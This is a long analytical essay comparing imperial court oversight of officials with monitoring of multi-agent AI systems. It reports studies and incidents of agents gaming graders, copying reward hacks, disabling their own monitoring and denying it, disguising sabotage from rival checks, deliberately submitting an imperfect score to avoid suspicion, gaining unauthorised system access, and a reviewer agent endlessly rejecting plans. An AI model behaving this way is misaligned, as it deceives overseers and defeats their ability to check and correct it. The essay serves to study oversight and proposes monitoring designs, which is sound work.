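A separate paymaster protects a reporter from losing his salary, but it doesn't stop him from taking bribes. If he earns 100 ounces of silver a year and the governor offers him 1,000, raising his pay to 200 will make little difference. The ruler would do better to make him fear that someone else will expose the bribe, as the Mughals tried to do by using secret writers.

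Surprise inspections can deter misuse with far fewer visits than announced ones. Suppose a granary keeper earns 25 taels a month by lending out part of the emergency grain, but would lose the equivalent of 900 taels if an inspector found it missing. If the inspector announces his visits, the keeper can borrow grain for the day. As long as borrowing costs him less than 25 taels, even monthly inspections won't stop him. If the inspector comes at random, an average of one visit every three years is enough to cancel the keeper's profit, because his expected loss is also 25 taels a month. The Ming's touring censors had some of this advantage, since officials did not always know when one would reach their county.

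A court can combine these protections. An unannounced inspector could measure the grain himself and then invite complaints from the town. The governor would have to get around all three checks to hide a shortage. But he could get around them all by bribing the inspector, so it is safer to have different people carry them out.

### How officials learn to manage the measure

Any measure gets less reliable once a ruler starts judging officials by it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed it in monetary policy. Suppose a magistrate gains 12 units of imperial favour for every tenth of a tael by which he understates the price of grain. The effort and risk of faking the first tenth are equivalent to losing 5 units, the second 10, the third 15, the fourth 20 and the fifth 25, so he will understate the price by two tenths. If the emperor comes to care twice as much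 about low prices, each tenth gains the magistrate 24 units, and he will understate the price by four tenths, which makes the figure less accurate just as the emperor gives it more weight.

He can reduce this effect by treating an odd price as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of good or bad government. But officials who have seen colleagues suffer after such questions will still try to avoid reporting odd prices, and the easiest way is to repeat last month's figure.

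Resident reporters create a similar problem, because the ruler's trust makes them worth corrupting. The vizier Nizam al-Mulk, who wanted to revive the postal intelligence service in eleventh-century Iran, wrote that the Seljuq sultan Alp Arslan refused to appoint such reporters. The sultan reasoned that his friends, sure of their own loyalty, would not bother to bribe them, while his enemies would befriend them and pay them well. He would then hear bad reports of his friends and good ones of his enemies. Nizam al-Mulk still thought a ruler needed informants, and suggested that the ruler choose men above suspicion and pay them himself.

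Alp Arslan's objection applies less to people who don't know they are informants. Nobody had thought to bribe the commanders whose remarks about rain exposed the Gansu fraud. If the court had then told every general to report the weather as a check on provincial treasurers, the treasurers would soon have tried to bribe the generals.

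## How layers of AI agents filter what people see

The Qianlong Emperor needed luck to discover the Gansu fraud. Someone who uses a team of AI agents is usually in a better position, because the software keeps a record of what each agent read, did and wrote. But that record can be very long, and people normally read only the summary.

### What passes down and what comes back

In Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, a person types a request to a main agent, which does some of the work itself and can hand the rest to subagents. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, an ordinary subagent starts with its tools, the project's standing instructions and a prompt written by the main agent. It does not see the person's conversation with the main agent or anything the main agent has found so far.

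Details can therefore disappear as instructions pass from the main agent to a subagent. Suppose the person tells the main agent that nobody should touch the billing code this week because an auditor is examining it. If the main agent leaves this out of the subagent's prompt, the subagent may rewrite the billing code without disobeying any instruction it received.

Much more disappears on the way up, because only the subagent's final message goes back. If a subagent reads 80,000 words of files and returns a 400-word report, the main agent receives one word for every 200 that the subagent read. Developers deliberately design it this way because an AI model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and raw search results would soon fill the space. In a 2025 article that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic called compression the essence of search and explained that subagents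 in its research system condense what they find for a lead agent.

The main agent may summarise the subagent's report again in its answer, unless the person has told it to reproduce the report word for word. Subagents can also have their own subagents. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main agent, with up to twenty running at once. A discovery in the bottom layer passes through three reports and the main agent's answer before the person reads about it. If each of these four messages keeps 90 percent of the content it receives, about 66 percent reaches the person.

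Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns developers that an orchestrator becomes an information bottleneck, and that critical details are often lost after several handoffs. In its example, one subagent finds a flaw in how a program checks passwords, and the flaw affects another subagent's work. The second subagent learns about it only if the orchestrator sees the connection and passes the finding on.

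### What a person can inspect

Claude Code's users can check what its subagents did, whereas Ming emperors often had to take their attendants' word for what a memorial contained. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the program displays the whole tree of subagents and stores a full transcript of each one's work in a separate file. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for its programming agent, Codex. Codex waits for all its subagents and gives the user one consolidated response, but the user can also open any subagent's thread and read it.

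Reading every transcript is still impractical. If twenty subagents each leave one that takes fifteen minutes to read, checking a single task takes five hours. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so someone who notices in March that a job went wrong in January may have nothing left to check.

Approvals in Claude Code are safer than they were in the Ming palace, where eunuchs wrote most of them. When a background subagent needs permission, the program asks the person directly and names the subagent. Messages from other agents don't count as approval. This prevents forged consent, but a busy person can still approve requests without thinking.

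### Missing and premature reports

Anthropic's documentation records some causes of false reports that the company has since fixed. Earlier versions of Claude Code sometimes gave a person the results of a background subagent that had not finished. The main agent now waits for a notice that the subagent is done. A subagent stopped by a server error could also return the error message as if it were a finding. The documentation doesn't show how often either fault occurred. Both look like ordinary software faults that Anthropic could fix without making the agents more honest.

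Agents can also fail to mention what only they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual agents held showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than the 50 percent expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

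Unlike a magistrate, these agents had no motive to hide anything. They either never volunteered the decisive fact or did not press it once the others seemed to agree. The task was designed so that the facts all the agents shared would mislead them, so groups should do better on most real questions. The agents also met as equals, whereas an orchestrator could ask each one separately what it knew, if it realised that it needed to.

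In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had told the agent that a source might be unreliable, so it was like a new emperor who had not yet met a dishonest official. But the reports overlapped, so a careful agent could notice which scout kept contradicting the others. Mythos 5 chose well about 85 percent of the time however often the scout lied, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

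Adding more agents helps less than one might hope, because copies of a model tend to behave alike. When Anthropic set 30 agents to build a game together, 18 independently chose the same name for their version of the project. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one mistake in five. If they miss mistakes independently of each other, all three will miss a given mistake less than 1 percent of the time, but if they are copies that miss the same mistakes, all three will miss it 20 percent of the time.

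### Pleasing the grader

Developers can create something like Prendergast's yes-men when they train AI models by reinforcement learning. A grader, which can be a program or another model, scores each attempt at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that instead.

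These two habits are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. Both copies were then given the same task. The more their behaviour differed, each towards what its documents said the grader rewarded, the more the model was following the grader.

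The researchers did not put the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might have recognised the test and changed its behaviour to suit the evaluators.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24 percent when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

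Historians would need two identical bureaucracies to run this experiment on the sorcery scare of 1768, one whose officials thought the emperor feared sorcerers and one whose officials thought he didn't. The AI experiment's result fits the yes-man model well. The late version also followed the grader rather than the company's leaders, as a magistrate might write his reports for the superior who evaluates him instead of for the emperor.

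OpenAI's customers never used these versions of o3, which came from a training run without any safety training. Most of the tests involved programming. When the researchers used harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use in code, the late version on average again followed the grader more than the early one did, but the increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks. The method also partly failed when the researchers tried it, before testing o3, on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks it could not show that a model trained to please users preferred users to the grader.

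Training a model to cheat on tests seems to make it shift further towards the grader's preferred style, though by very different amounts. The average shift rose from 33 points to 86 in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

Højmark and colleagues also classify a monitor that watches an agent as a kind of grader. An agent with this habit might behave well mainly when it expects the monitor to check it.

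### Copying a teammate's cheat

Qing officials hid disasters together partly because each expected the others to return the favour, but AI agents can end up breaking a rule together without any such bargain. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the test, and told any agent that could not finish honestly to stop and explain why.

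When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. The software marked a program "accepted" in this record if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

The software's approval strongly influenced agents even before any had cheated. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members broke the rule. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepted programs that passed the visible tests. The rule was the same for everyone, but this sentence suggested that nobody would enforce it. Of 68 agents who worked alone but received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not receive it.

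Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 percent copied an accepted one.

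This differs from the collusion in Gansu. Vaid's agents shared no profits and had no reason to fear retaliation from one another. They got their method from a cheat in the record and seemed to take the label as permission. Hiding an informant's name, which could help in a Qing province, would therefore do little here.

Replacing AI agents worked better against cheating than moving officials did against fraud. When the same agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had seen cheating accepted cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When new agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The fraud in Gansu passed from one treasurer to the next, but a new AI agent may inherit much less of its predecessor's tendency to cheat.

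Four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the 94 percent is not a general rate for AI. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, but not in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking of companies may depend on the task. Every problem contained a test that no program could pass without cheating, so the pressure to cheat was stronger than in most programming work.

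### Interfering with oversight

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, so anyone relying on its account would have believed that the monitoring was still intact. ABC News reported that the company thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

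Agents have also used deception to evade one another's monitoring. Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to convert the same program, each to a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The agents soon began to sabotage each other. One planned to make its version of the program identify itself as a rival's version, so that the rival's automatic checks would leave it alone. Another disguised a script for killing competing processes as a system health monitor. Many groups eventually made peace, as happened in 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5.

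An agent may even make its work look worse to avoid attention. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that obtained the answers to a test without authorisation. The model submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Chancellors made of software

Niu argues that a gradual loss of control is a more immediate danger of AI in government than a sudden one. Officials keep the right to sign decisions, while the software that finds documents, ranks them and drafts replies does more and more of the judging. *The Chancellor Trap* matches three parts of this software to three Chinese courts.

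Niu compares training on human approval to the Qin court, where Zhao Gao called a deer a horse. In this training, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the first model learns to agree. Niu likens the second model to Zhao because it penalizes true but unwelcome answers.

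The comparison captures the pressure on reports, but Zhao's test worked because the officials could see how their colleagues answered, and a model in training usually can't see how others answer. Vaid's shared record seems closer to the story. The written rule forbade cheating, but the agents could see from the record that cheats succeeded, and most of them cheated too.

Document retrieval in AI systems resembles the work of the Tang commissioners who decided which memorials the emperor saw first. Many AI systems answer a question by first searching a collection of texts. The software turns the question and each document into long lists of numbers, measures how closely the lists match, and passes only the best matches to the model. Suppose an official asks whether a benefit programme is working, and the system keeps the ten closest documents out of 5,000. The tenth scores 0.74. A report of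 wrongly rejected claims scores 0.71 because it is about hardship and appeals and hardly mentions the programme's name. The official never sees the report, even though the scoring formula, unlike the commissioners, has no interests of its own.

Niu's third comparison is with the Ming drafted reply, which was easier to approve than to replace. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu treats this as a structural failure, because the draft looked professional and checking it meant interrupting the work. I think this understates the lawyer's responsibility. Looking up whether a court case exists takes minutes, whereas an emperor who doubted a report from Sichuan had to send someone there.

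Anthropic warns that an AI reviewer told only to check whether the work is good will approve whatever it receives.

### Do fewer recorded incidents mean safer AI?

Niu also looks for signs that well-organised governments hide AI failures, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu checks whether a public database of AI incidents, which relies on press reports and other public sources, has at least one entry. Niu then compares this with the country's score the previous year on a United Nations index of online government services. The one-year lag leaves eight years per country, or 80 observations in total.

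Countries were less likely to have a recorded incident after their digital services had improved. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of an incident being recorded. This estimate is very uncertain, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to twenty points. A second method gives a somewhat firmer result, but it can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain fewer than 80 separate measurements.

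If the link is real, it still has more than one possible explanation, because the number of recorded incidents depends on both how many failures occur and what share of them become public. A country with 20 failures a year, of which 10 percent become public, will record two. It will record one if better administration halves the failures, if the failures stay at 20 but only 5 percent become public, or if they double to 40 and only 2.5 percent do. The database can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, the decade without impeachments after 1800 could mean that officials were honest or that censors were frightened.

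Niu acknowledges that the data can't settle this, but leans towards silence as the explanation and points to two scandals. In Australia, an automated system called Robodebt demanded money from welfare recipients and left them to prove they didn't owe it. In the Netherlands, a risk-scoring program helped label innocent parents as benefit fraudsters. Both countries had excellent digital services, and in both the harm built up for a long time before the public heard much about it. These cases show that a quiet record can hide serious harm, but not how often it does, because quiet systems that worked well did not become scandals.

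A government could find out more by picking 500 automated decisions at random and having people decide them again from the original files. If both the share of wrong decisions and the number of recorded incidents fell, the system probably became safer.

### Does the principal-agent frame fit AI?

In the models of courts in the earlier sections, an official wants something and can choose whether to deceive. Many of the AI failures above can happen without any motive or choice to deceive. For example, a subagent's error message can be mistaken for a finding, or a search can leave out a document.

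One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to change what an agent expects to gain and see whether its reports change. Højmark and colleagues ran nearly this test on o3. The early version reacted only a little to what it believed about the grader, while the late version reacted strongly. The principal-agent frame may therefore describe the same model badly early in training and quite well near the end.

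Even when an agent responds to rewards, the economists' results may not carry over to AI. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) found existing models of limited use for judging the dangers of advanced AI. The models rarely deal with an agent far more capable than its principal, and their conclusions often change when an assumption changes. They also tend to assume that the agent works for pay and that someone can enforce its contract.

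That last assumption makes the calculations about magistrates hard to apply to subagents. A subagent has no silver to lose and often stops running once it has sent its report, so threatening it with a penalty next year makes little sense. It received most of its rewards during training, and they affect its work now through the habits they formed. A developer who wants to change its incentives generally has to retrain it or change what it believes about who is checking its work.

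In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) argues that the economics and law of agency identify the right problems: an AI agent knows things its user doesn't, has discretion over how to carry out a task, and may not serve the user loyally. The first two problems arise whether or not the agent wants anything. Kolt is much less confident about the traditional remedies, warning that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act very fast, in great numbers, and for reasons people can't interpret.

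Kolt's position is compatible with most of Carlier and Davidson's doubts. The frame helps find the places where a report can go wrong, such as a handover that nobody checks. The photo-moving system that lost a year of pictures had such a handover, though it had no motive to deceive. But the frame is a poor basis for calculating how large a penalty would keep an AI agent honest.

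## Experiments that organise AI agents like historical governments

If reports go wrong at handovers, changing who reports to whom should change what reaches the top. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) gave the same task to teams of AI agents organised like seven different governments.

### Seven governments and a lone agent

Three teams were modelled on the commanderies and counties of Qin and Han China, the Soviet party-state and the Mongol empire. In these teams, each agent did its part and passed the work to the next. The team based on Edo Japan, which the Tokugawa shoguns ruled from 1603 to 1868, had a coordinator and four agents working in parallel. The Athenian team put each proposal to seven voters. For comparison, Fei and colleagues also gave the tasks to a single agent.

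In the Tang team, an agent playing the Secretariat drafted a plan and another playing the Chancellery reviewed it. If the Chancellery approved the plan, six ministry agents carried it out; otherwise it went back to the Secretariat for revision. The American team had five reviewers, and a rejection by any of them ended the task.

The Qin-Han and Edo teams each had a side observer, named after the *yushi* (censors) and the *metsuke* (the shogunate's inspectors) respectively. The observer did none of the work, but after each step it received the record so far and could add a warning or force a decision. It therefore saw far more than a Qing censor who relied on rumours in Beijing.

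Fei and colleagues ran every team with three AI models: MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller benchmark, or set of test tasks, had 23 short jobs such as drafting emails and managing a calendar. The larger one had 104 jobs that took several steps. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Team | Small: MiniMax | Small: Kimi | Small: Gemini | Large: MiniMax | Large: Kimi | Large: Gemini |
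|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
| Qin-Han (line, observer) | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 25.4 |
| Soviet (line) | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 47.1 | 55.5 | 23.6 |
| Mongol (line) | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Tang (one reviewer) | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
| American (five reviewers) | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
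| Edo (parallel, observer) | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
| Athenian (voting) | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

On the smaller benchmark, a different government scored highest with each model. The Tang team came first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. Fei and colleagues write that the best and worst institutions were more than 57 points apart within a single model. This is true for Kimi and Gemini, where the gaps between governments were 59 and 61 points, but the MiniMax figure compares the Tang team with the lone agent, which is not an institution. The lowest-scoring government with MiniMax was the American one, 45 points behind Tang.

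On the larger benchmark, the gap between best and worst shrank to 8–12 points, and the Tang team scored within about two points of the lone agent with every model.

The Qin-Han team was the only one to beat the lone agent in all six comparisons, but its observer, the censor, may not be the reason. The Soviet line came within three points of the Qin-Han team on the larger benchmark without an observer. The Edo team had one and still did worse than the lone agent on that benchmark with two of the three models. Fei and colleagues did not run the Qin-Han or Edo team without its observer, so the observers' contribution is unknown.

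### A reviewer who never approves

When the team ran on Kimi, the Chancellery agent kept sending plans back, up to 15 times in a row. The software stopped every task after 32 steps, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached that limit without approval. The average task took 26.7 steps, compared with 5.9 when the same team ran on MiniMax. Fei and colleagues call this a gate loop, which happens when a reviewer insists on something the planner can't produce.

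The software could force approval after a set number of rejections, and the Tang design had an override in the emperor's name, but evidently neither ended these loops. Forced approval would also have let a bad plan through, so it might be better to tell a person about the disagreement after two or three rejections.

The loops led the Tang team to use about 89,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task with Kimi, while the lone agent used 4,000 and got practically the same score. But the loops may not explain why the Tang team's score was low. Four teams whose plans could not go back for revision did even worse with Kimi. Kimi also scored higher on the harder benchmark than on the smaller, easier one in every team except the Mongol one, which suggests that it had some particular difficulty with the easier benchmark, perhaps in using the tools. With Gemini, the Tang team's average of only 5.6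 steps per task shows that it failed without looping.

Even a few rejections can make work worse. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two kinds of team that wrote reports about 43 laptops. The agents' roles, tools and models were the same, but in one kind the manager could order up to two revisions, and in the other it could only comment. Teams whose managers could order revisions used 51.5 percent more tokens, and AI judges rated their reports slightly less useful. The two kinds of team wrote indistinguishable first drafts. When told to revise, writers mostly kept the text and added words like "may" and "could".

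Agachan and colleagues conclude that the power to reject helps when a manager can verify the work and hurts when it can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports only the second claim, because both kinds of team got nearly every laptop specification right, leaving the manager no factual errors to correct. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports and disagreed about which kind of team wrote better. Agachan and colleagues also cite a contrasting result from *OrgAgent* (2026), which arranges agents in layers for governance, execution and compliance, like a company. Its hierarchy did better than a flat team on reading comprehension and other questions with checkable answers.

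### Was it the structure?

Fei and colleagues say they varied only the form of government, but they count each agent's prompt as part of it. Each prompt described an institutional character and how it should behave, so a Tang minister and an Edo official had different instructions as well as different places in the structure. The teams also differed in size.

Each team seems to have attempted each benchmark only once per model. On the smaller benchmark, one task going from failure to full marks moves the score by 4.3 points, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

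Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled more variables in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same task prompts, tools and computing budget. A team with a central coordinator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent on a planning game. These results support Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the best structure depends on the task.

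Kim and colleagues also report that teams whose agents never consult one another amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did, so a coordinator probably prevents far fewer wrong results than the first two figures suggest.

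### Misconduct under different structures

Task scores also leave out misconduct. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) gave agents government offices, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three stylised systems labelled communist, socialist and US federal. Another AI model then searched the transcripts for abuses. With GPT-5 mini, at least one serious failure occurred in 87.5 percent of runs under the communist system, 75 percent under the federal system and 30 percent under the socialist system, which spread authority more widely. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the federal system was the worst at 80 percent, followed by the communist system at 40 percent and the socialist system at 10 percent.

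Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, but only after excluding models that failed almost everywhere. One small Qwen model failed in every run under all three systems. Each percentage also seems to be based on only about ten runs.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, had teams of AI consultants write business proposals, and sampled 90 ways of organising the teams, including hierarchies and flat structures. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote more profitable but less ethical proposals than a single agent did, and this gap did not depend strongly on how the team was organised. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared for business proposals but stayed as large as before in a separate programming task.

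The transcripts suggest one way that teams came to overlook ethics. Colleagues ignored emails from agents who raised concerns, then left those agents off later emails. The final proposal could therefore reach the client without any sign that someone had objected.

### Which errors reach the top

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the messages between agents, for example by dropping them or removing part of the evidence. They compared agents arranged in a line, a team under a supervisor, and a line with a second path that took the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the decision. The line with the second path completed 53 percent of its tasks, while the other two arrangements each completed about 3 percent.

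Much of this difference follows from the design, since many of the faults affected the only route evidence could take in the other two teams. The second path changed the result by less than one point when the fault came before the two paths split. Qing palace memorials had the same limit when the governor himself lied. The second path also reduced failures that gave no immediate warning only from 17.6 to 16.6 percent of runs.

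Senior agents catch some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents act as judges, parliamentary committee chairs and conference chairs, using subordinates' material that the researchers had prepared. The judges repeated a false fact planted in a lawyer's argument in only 2.9 percent of rulings, since the correct fact was in the case record. Committee chairs often omitted witnesses' warnings about the limits of a finding, such as that it came from a small sample and covered only one region. Depending on the model, they dropped both such warnings from 20 to 65 percent of the claims they cited.

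A second layer of review almost never overturned the first. In the conference test, one agent recommended whether to accept a paper, and another made the final decision using the same documents. When Xie and colleagues set a majority of vague reviews against one detailed review, the second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases.

An auditor who reads only reports can also repeat their mistakes. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) planted a fault at one point in a supply chain of six agents, then asked another model to read the agents' reports and identify where the fault began. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the auditor was right 26 percent of the time using the reports and 64 percent using the original documents. When no agent had named the true source, its accuracy was 4 percent with the reports and 60 percent with the documents. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku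 4.5, which named the true source more often, the auditor was equally accurate overall with either.

Arslan then deleted the line in which each agent named the suspected source. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4 to 45 percent when no agent had been right, but fell from 71 to 56 percent when at least one had been. Hiding subordinates' conclusions therefore improves overall accuracy only if all of them are wrong often enough.

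Sometimes the reports contain no visible error. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes chains in which one agent read a coordinated set of social media comments. The comments shifted that agent's judgement, but the agents almost never repeated the claims in them, so a person reading the transcripts would have struggled to spot the influence. Some models were four times as susceptible as others, while the arrangement of the chain made no difference.

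### A test with a misreporting subagent

These experiments do not show which structure best exposes a subordinate who misreports. An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), tested a related question by making some agents faulty. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear chains. These figures measure errors in the team's answers, not whether any agent at the top learned that a member was unreliable.

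In a direct test, researchers could ask a team of agents to move a shop's customer records to a new database and tell the owner whether it is safe to delete the old copy. One subagent loses 300 records, and the researchers instruct it to report that everything went well. They then check whether the team's final message discloses the loss, denies it or leaves it out. They also need runs in which no records go missing, because a team that always warned the owner would catch every lie, but its warnings wouldn't help the owner decide.

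The models and prompts should stay the same, apart from the lines that tell each agent whom to report to. Four arrangements would cover the main historical devices:

| Arrangement | Historical counterpart | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain line | Routine memorial | Any lie the next agent can't check |
| Line with a reviewer who can return reports | Tang Chancellery | A false report that is complete and consistent |
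| Line with a side observer | Censor | A loss that left no trace in the record |
| Second worker who writes directly to the owner | Palace memorial | An error in a source both workers use |

Researchers should run each arrangement twice, once with supervisors who see only reports and once with supervisors who can also open the database. Arslan's results suggest that this access could matter more than the arrangement. Researchers should also vary how the subagent misleads its supervisors, because Xie and colleagues found very different results for false facts and missing warnings. The subagent could give a false total, say nothing about the loss, or call it "a minor discrepancy".

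If the owner learned of the loss in 50 percent of runs under one arrangement and 70 percent under another, researchers would need about 93 runs of each to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. With 23 runs of each, they could reliably detect only differences of nearly 40 percentage points or more. Four arrangements, two levels of access and three lies make 24 combinations, which would take 2,232 runs at 93 runs each. The runs without a loss would add 744, bringing the total to about 3,000, roughly a tenth of what Zhou and colleagues carried out.

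A subagent that lies on instruction may lie differently from one that lies unprompted. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) produced unprompted lies by giving agents a download tool that didn't work. Some agents invented the file's contents, saved them and reported success. Breaking a tool in the database test would produce similar false reports, though researchers could not control how often they occurred. Researchers could also measure how large a lie is, as *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) does in a game by comparing what agents promise to contribute with what they give.

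Researchers could then test for collusion by letting the lying subagent exchange messages with the observer before the observer reports, and counting how many losses the owner still hears about.

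## Monitoring designs for AI agents and the conditions they need

Until someone runs such tests, people who use teams of AI agents have to choose safeguards on weaker evidence. The imperial courts' methods suggest five designs, and the courts' failures show what each design needs to work.

To compare how much staff time the monitoring designs take, suppose an insurance company has an orchestrator whose subagents settle 10,000 claims a month. Each subagent writes a report on its claim, and the orchestrator condenses the reports into one page for the claims manager. In 50 of the reports, the subagent states that it read the customer's documents when it never opened them. A person needs 15 minutes to check one report against the full record of what the subagent did.

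### Direct reports and random reading

The manager could have every subagent save its report in a folder that the orchestrator can't edit. Each month a program would pick 100 reports at random, and a person would read the full record behind each one. The manager would then compare what the person found with the orchestrator's page.

The Qing palace memorial worked in a similar way when only a few officials could send one and the emperor handled them himself. As the volume grew, the Grand Council's staff took over the direct channel. The insurance company would have the same problem with volume from the first month, because no manager can read 10,000 reports. Random selection reduces the reading without creating a new gatekeeper, provided that neither the orchestrator nor the subagents can influence or predict which reports are chosen.

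A sample of 100 reports may still miss the problem. If 50 of 10,000 reports are bad, each report the reader opens has a 99.5 percent chance of being sound. The chance that all 100 are sound is about 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61 percent, so the reader has only about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one bad report. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 600 reports, or 150 hours of reading. The company could spread this work over six months, but then it might not discover the fault until the sixth month.

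Reading transcripts at random is almost useless for finding rare faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of the four.

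A sample also can't include anything missing from the list it comes from. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed another set of transcripts with internet access. Staff noticed this set while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, which nobody could have found by reading more of the original 141,000. The insurance company therefore needs a numbered list of every job, which the software that starts the jobs can keep automatically.

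It is also unclear whether subagents must report to a person at all. In the published version of *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Kolt leaves open whether a subagent should have to disclose information only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the user at the top. Under the law of agency, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes that his principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach the principal. A user who starts an AI orchestrator may never have thought about its subagents and has even less information about them than the orchestrator has, which is a good reason to let them report to the user directly. The drawback is that a subagent sees only its part of the job, so it may alarm the user about something that the orchestrator's information shows to be harmless.

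### A monitor outside the chain of command

The company could also have another AI model read all 10,000 records. This monitor would receive them from the software that runs the agents and send its alarms directly to the manager. The orchestrator would have no influence over which model does the monitoring, what it reads or what happens to its alarms.

Censors needed the same protection and could do little without it, as Wei Zhongxian's rise showed. Even so, Miao and colleagues found less concealment where censors were more active.

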